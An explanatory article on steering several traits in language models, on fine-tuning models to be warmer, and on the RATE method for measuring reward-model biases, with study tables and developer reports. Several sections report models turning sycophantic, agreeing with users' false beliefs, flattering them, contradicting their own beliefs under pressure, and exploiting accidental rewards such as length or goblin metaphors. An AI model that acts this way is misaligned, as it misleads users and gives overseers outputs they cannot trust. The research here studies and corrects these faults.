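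Some systems set a reading to a chosen value instead of adding a fixed amount, and then the order can matter. Suppose both readings start at zero and the cosine between their vectors is 0.3. Setting the first reading to 8 raises the second to 2.4. Raising the second to 8 then takes another 5.6 along its vector, which pushes the first up to 9.7. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) reports that making the vectors orthogonal, so that their cosine is zero, solves both problems.

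*Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found that making all its personality vectors strictly orthogonal greatly weakened their effect. It therefore separated only pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.5, arguing that some traits share meaning the model needs to write coherently. Ong and colleagues also cite work by Bhandari and colleagues in which traits continued to interfere after their vectors had been made orthogonal, as would happen if later layers can reconnect them.

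Learned methods try to avoid applying every vector everywhere. *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention* (2025) trains gates that decide which vectors to apply at each word, and its training favors orthogonal vectors but doesn't require them. *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025) trains one nonlinear classifier for all the attributes and moves the activation in whatever direction raises the wanted ones. Unlike a fixed vector, this direction can change with the text. *ORBIT* (2026) notes that such methods can capture more of the model's structure but need training. Large steps can still spoil the output.

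*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) combined persona vectors in pairs and found that the two vectors undermined each other only when both traits were easy to steer. Traits the model already showed by default stayed stable and acted as anchors.

Cho and colleagues tried to fix five side effects in which prompting for one style weakened another. They either asked for both styles in the prompt or added a steering vector for the weakened style. The table shows how often answers beat a neutral answer on each style when the prompt asked for only the first style and when it asked for both.

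| Styles and model | First style: asked alone → both | Second style: first asked alone → both |
|---|---|---|
| Concise, expert (Llama 3) | 81% → 48% | 28% → 71% |
| Efficient, helpful (Llama 3) | 53% → 39% | 29% → 95% |
| Curious, empathetic (Llama 3) | 82% → 93% | 44% → 88% |
| Engaging, impartial (Qwen3) | 98% → 99% | 30% → 48% |
| Polite, efficient (Qwen3) | 70% → 98% | 44% → 64% |

Asking for expertise as well as concision restored the expertise but made the answers no more concise than neutral ones. Steering did slightly worse on both, with 37 per cent for concision and 66 per cent for expertise. But when the prompt asked for both curiosity and empathy, both increased, so the original loss of empathy was not an inevitable result of curiosity.

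## What happens when a model is trained towards one attribute?

Training changes a model's weights, so a trained attribute shows up in its answers by default, whereas steering stops when someone switches it off. Developers train chatbots this way to give them a personality, such as warm or playful, and usually want the facts in the answers to stay the same. In experiments, models trained to be warmer also gave less accurate answers, though researchers disagree about how much of the loss comes from warmth and how much from the training itself.

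### Training on warmer answers

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) used style transfer to produce the training data for *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that users had donated to ShareGPT, a public collection, and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 answers to be warmer. They define warmth as how much an answer suggests friendliness and good intentions.

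An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes the instructions GPT-4o received for rewriting messages. It had to use caring language, reassure users and validate their feelings, while preserving all factual details, keeping additions minimal and leaving code and quotations unchanged. The researchers checked the content of 50 rewritten messages against the originals. If one answer in a hundred had gained a false statement, checking 50 would have missed the problem about 60 per cent of the time.

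Validating a feeling can also come close to validating a belief. If a user is afraid that a vaccine made them ill, saying "I understand why you're worried" accepts only the fear, while saying "you're right to be worried" partly accepts the claim. Some of the warm answers may therefore have taught the models to agree, even though their facts were intact.

Ibrahim and colleagues used these answers to fine-tune five models: Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o. They then asked each model 500 questions on general knowledge, 500 on common misconceptions and 500 on medicine, along with 125 that tested whether it would promote conspiracy theories. The models answered in free text, and GPT-4o marked the answers.

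The warm models made more errors on every test, with average increases of 8.6 percentage points for medicine, 8.4 for misconceptions, 5.4 for conspiracy theories and 4.9 for general knowledge. The paper's abstract mentions increases of 10 to 30 points, which can only describe particular models or conditions because these averages are all lower. In an Oxford Internet Institute summary's example about the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack, a warm model might call coughing an interesting response and add that it can sometimes provide relief.

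The researchers also added personal remarks or false beliefs to the questions, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

| Addition to the question | Extra errors, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 7.4 |
| The user is sad | 11.9 |
| The user admires or defers to the model | 5.2 |
| The user states a false belief | 11.0 |
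| The user states a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Agreeing with a user's false belief is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the original models' when the user stated a false belief, but it was already about 7 points higher when the user stated no belief, so only about 4 points reflect greater sycophancy.

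Standard tests would have missed most of this. The warm models did about as well as the originals on mathematics and on the multiple-choice test MMLU, except that the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average rise in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

### What does the cold control rule out?

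Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the style of the new answers. To check for this, Ibrahim and colleagues trained Qwen, the larger Llama and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the answers rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. They were consistently lower than the warm models' error rates, and statistically significantly so in 79 per cent of conditions.

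This rules out the idea that any fine-tuning on these conversations, or any rewriting by GPT-4o, makes a model much less accurate. It doesn't show how much harm warmth does, because the cold style may itself improve accuracy. Suppose fine-tuning in any style adds 4 points to the error rate, warmth adds another 3, and coldness removes 4. The warm model's error rate would then be 7 points higher than the original model's, and the cold model's would be the same as the original's. Separating these effects requires a third model trained on the original answers.

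The control was also less exact for GPT-4o. Cold training was unstable at the learning rate used for warm training, so the researchers used a lower one, which changes the weights less at each step. They used identical settings for both styles with the Qwen and Llama models.

Accuracy also often fell when the researchers put the warmth instructions into a prompt instead of training the models, although the drops were smaller and less consistent. When the questions contained false beliefs, accuracy fell by up to 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama. Damage from fine-tuning can't explain these losses, so they are separate evidence that warmth matters.

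### A control with no change of tone

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added the missing control in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They built a larger set of 15,870 ShareGPT conversations and trained one version of each model on the original answers and another on warm rewrites. The table shows how much each version's accuracy changed from before this training, in percentage points, with the original answers first and the warm rewrites second.

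| Model | Misconceptions | General knowledge | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −9 / −9 | −2 / −6 | −2 / −3 |
| Qwen3 8B | −9 / −6 | −5 / −9 | −3 / −4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 8B version | −3 / −2 | −14 / −5 | −10 / −9 |

The average loss was 6.3 points with the original answers and 5.9 with the warm ones, so warmth did not add to the loss on these tests. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause of the loss is a mismatch between the training conversations and the test questions.

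Their experiment differs from the first one in ways that could hide an effect of warmth. It used about ten times as many conversations and only small models, which may be more easily damaged. The questions on misconceptions and medicine were multiple-choice, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues found errors in free text. The sycophancy test could not have shown much harm, because the untrained models already resisted the user's opinion in only 4 to 6 per cent of cases.

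A second experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests that tone does matter for honesty. They collected 4,803 examples closer to the tests and had GPT-4o write two sets of answers, one always warm and the other in a tone suited to the subject, such as direct for mathematics, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. Most scores fell much less than before when models were trained on either set, which supports their point about mismatched data. But on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts the belief it otherwise states, the always-warm models scored lower than the others in all three model families (27 against 42 per cent, 22 against 51, and 55 against 62). Warmth may not explain the whole gap, because the second set also included firm answers to questions that invite sycophancy.

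Shi and colleagues also tested SocioT Warmth, the automatic measure that Ibrahim and colleagues had used to track warmth. It compares how likely a text is after openings like "My friend said" and "The stranger said". The measure matched people's judgements of which of two answers was more empathetic only 31 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. However, empathy is not quite the same as warmth, and human raters in the first study had confirmed that the trained models' answers were warmer.

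Together, the two studies show that fine-tuning on casual conversations can explain losses of this size in small models, but not that it explains the losses in larger models, where cold training did little harm.

It is also unclear why warmth would cause errors. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often soften the truth to be kind, so warm language and inaccurate statements appear together in training texts. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies a related problem, compliance with unsafe requests, and proposes that the directions for warmth and compliance overlap inside the model. Before fine-tuning, this overlap was high in Llama 3.1 8B but already low in the Mistral and Qwen models, so overlap is unlikely to be the general explanation.

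### What developers report

Developers have seen similar changes in their own products. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it three days later, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes had weakened the influence of the main reward.

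Users can prefer answers that don't serve them well. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) describes experiments by Cheng and colleagues with 2,405 participants. Socially validating answers changed people's judgements of responsibility and their intentions to repair a relationship, but people still preferred these answers.

xAI's Grok 4.1, released in November 2025, came top in a test of emotional intelligence. But The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* reports that its sycophancy score rose from 0.07 for Grok 4 to 0.19 in the version that reasons before answering. Its rate of deception on MASK rose from 0.43 to 0.49. Two releases of a commercial model differ in many ways, so this comparison can't show that empathy caused the change.

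Anthropic tested whether its models could change course partway through conversations in which an older model may have been sycophantic. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so appropriately in 37 per cent of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5 per cent and Opus 4.5 in 10 per cent. The company sees a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. It had trained Haiku to push back more, which testers sometimes found excessive, and had reduced this tendency in Opus. However, in simulated conversations that started afresh, all three models scored 70 to 85 per cent lower for sycophancy than the earlier Opus 4.1, so a gentler manner did not cause the same problem there.

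### Rewarding an attribute that nobody chose

Developers chose warmth deliberately, but preference training can also strengthen an attribute by accident. In preference training, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

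where r_A and r_B are the two scores. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly.

Suppose people choosing between pairs of answers care only about correctness, but the correct answer is also the longer one in 70 per cent of the pairs. A crude reward model based only on length fits these choices best by scoring the longer answer higher by ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. The language model can then raise its score by 0.85 by adding words to a wrong answer. Real reward models also use the content, but length can still affect the score when they can't identify the correct answer. Bullet points or a confident tone can raise the score in the same way if they are more common in the preferred answers.

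Language models that judge answers can have similar biases, which may partly explain why concise answers seemed less expert in the tests by Cho and colleagues.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the effects of an accidental reward in a commercial system. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI found that answers in an optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins. These answers mentioned goblins about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT's answers.

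The cause was a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality's playful style. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward tended to be higher for answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than for answers to the same problem without them. The developers had applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training the words became more common by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. OpenAI explains that such a habit can spread when later training reuses answers the model wrote earlier.

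A harmless word like "goblin" was easy to count. A slight increase in confidence would be harder to notice, even though it could mislead more people.

### Corrections in use

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward that favoured the creatures and filtered the training data for their names. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction in its coding tool, Codex, to suppress the habit.

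xAI corrects behaviour through the reward as well. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), which names sycophancy and overconfidence among the harmful tendencies the company assesses, says that a language model judges how severe the undesirable behaviour in an answer is and that training lowers the answer's reward accordingly. This makes the correction depend on the judge. If the judge mistakes a justified firm answer for overconfidence, the penalty will teach the model to hedge.

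Another option is to add better examples. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 training data on relationship guidance, and the model's rate of sycophancy in that area was half that of Opus 4.6. The company also saw improvements in other areas. Shi and colleagues made a similar correction with answers whose tone was matched to the subject. All three of their small models became less sycophantic, but even the best resisted the user's opinion less than 10 per cent of the time.

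### Measuring a reward by rewriting twice

To correct a bias in a reward model, a developer first has to measure it. The simplest way is to compare the average score of long answers with that of short ones, but long answers may also be more accurate or better written. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, instead ask how the score would change if an answer gained or lost one attribute and stayed the same in every other way. Averaged over many answers, this is the attribute's causal effect on the reward:

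effect = E[R(x, y(1)) − R(x, y(0))]

Here R is the reward model, x is the user's prompt, and y(1) and y(0) are versions of the answer with and without the attribute.

A language model can produce the missing version by style transfer, but it often changes other things too. GPT-4o, for example, corrects typos when asked only to change the sentiment. RATE therefore rewrites each answer twice, first to change the attribute and then to change it back, and compares the two rewrites with each other.

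Suppose that an attribute is worth 1.0 to the reward model and that the rewriter's polish is worth 0.5.

| Version of the answer | Attribute | Polish | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | no | 3.0 |
| First rewrite | no | yes | 2.5 |
| Second rewrite | yes | yes | 3.5 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives 3.0 − 2.5 = 0.5, because the gain from polish offsets half of the loss from removing the attribute. Both rewrites are polished, so comparing them gives the right answer, 3.5 − 2.5 = 1.0.

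A single rewrite makes the opposite error when the original lacks the attribute. The original scores 2.0 and its polished rewrite with the attribute scores 3.5, so the estimate is 1.5. If a dataset contains equal numbers of both kinds of answer and they all gain equally from polish, the estimates of 0.5 and 1.5 average to 1.0. But the average is misleading if one group is larger or gains more from polish.

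The same reasoning applies to the experiments on warmth. Warm and cold training answers had both gone through GPT-4o, so both had any general polish it added. Shi and colleagues, however, compared warm rewrites with original answers. If GPT-4o improved the answers while making them warmer, this could have hidden some of the harm from warmth.

### When does the polish cancel?

Reber and colleagues prove that double rewriting gives the right effect on average under two assumptions. The first is that the unintended changes don't depend on whether the rewriter is adding or removing the attribute. The second is that the reward is a sum,

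R = R₁(attribute, fixed features) + R₂(features the rewriter may change)

where the fixed features, such as the topic, survive every rewrite. The expected difference between the two rewrites is then the effect of the attribute in R₁ plus the difference between their average values of R₂. Both rewrites draw their unintended changes from the same distribution, so this last difference is zero.

The first assumption fails if, for example, the attribute is length and the rewriter adds bullet points whenever it lengthens an answer and removes them whenever it shortens one. If bullet points add 0.4 to the score, the short rewrite in the example still scores 2.5, but the long one scores 3.9. RATE's estimate of the effect of length is now 1.4, which wrongly includes the 0.4 from the bullet points. Starting from a short original gives the same wrong estimate, and so would a third or fourth rewrite,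 because the bullet points appear and disappear along with the extra words.

The second assumption fails if, for instance, polish adds 0.5 to the score of a short answer but only 0.2 to the score of a long one. The two rewrites would then score 2.5 and 3.2. The difference of 0.7 is the correct effect of length for polished answers, but lengthening an unpolished answer would still add 1.0.

Changing an answer's sentiment can break the first assumption, because it can also change what the answer claims. In one of the paper's examples, a list of what a degree in criminal justice is "able to" do for a student became a list of what it is "unable to" do. The reward model's score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, and the second rewrite raised it to 0.109. RATE treats the difference of 0.070 between the two rewrites as an effect of sentiment, but the reward model may have scored the first rewrite lower because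 it no longer addressed the question. Rewriting twice can't separate these explanations, because the claim reverses each time the sentiment does.

### What RATE found in real reward models

Reber and colleagues first tested RATE where they knew the right answer. They added typos only to film reviews that started with a vowel, then measured how much starting with a vowel changed a reward model's score. The effect should be about zero. One misspelled review scored −7.6, and both of its typo-free rewrites scored −5.6. Comparing the original with a single rewrite makes the opening vowel appear to lower the score by 2 points, while double rewriting compares the two rewrites and gives zero. As they added more typos, the estimates from simple averages and single rewrites grew more negative, but RATE's stayed near zero.

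In a second test, they measured the effect of length on a sentiment classifier, which should also be close to zero. They selected reviews so that positive ones were increasingly likely to be long. As this artificial link grew stronger, the estimates from simple averages followed it closely, those from single rewrites changed slightly, and those from RATE did not change.

Reber and colleagues then applied RATE to several leading reward models. Comparing simple averages gave much larger estimates than RATE for the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness, but smaller ones for sentiment. They conclude that the apparent "length bias" of these models may be mostly an artefact of comparing averages.

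The printed examples for length show how this happens. One short, carelessly typed answer about the history of video games scored 0.117 with the reward model ArmoRM. Its longer rewrite scored 0.155, but when GPT-4o shortened that rewrite, the score fell only to 0.147, so most of the gain came from changes other than length. Across the eight printed examples, the average effect of length is 0.019 with single rewriting and 0.002 with double rewriting. Eight examples are too few for a reliable estimate, but they fit the general result.

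The size of the effect also depends on how much longer GPT-4o makes an answer when asked only for a "longer" one. If it adds just a sentence or two, a small effect doesn't show that adding three paragraphs would also barely change the reward model's score.

Developers can also use RATE to check whether a correction worked. NCSOFT built a reward model to reduce several suspected biases of an earlier model, FsfairX, including a preference for length. RATE showed less improvement on length than simple averages did, and the new model may have started to penalise complexity. A developer who relied on averages could have corrected a bias that was mostly absent and introduced another.

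Training can make answers longer even if length itself has little effect on the reward. If the reward model gives higher scores to answers with more relevant details, a language model can raise its reward by adding details, which makes its answers longer. Reber and colleagues measured only the reward models, not how a language model trained on these rewards would behave.
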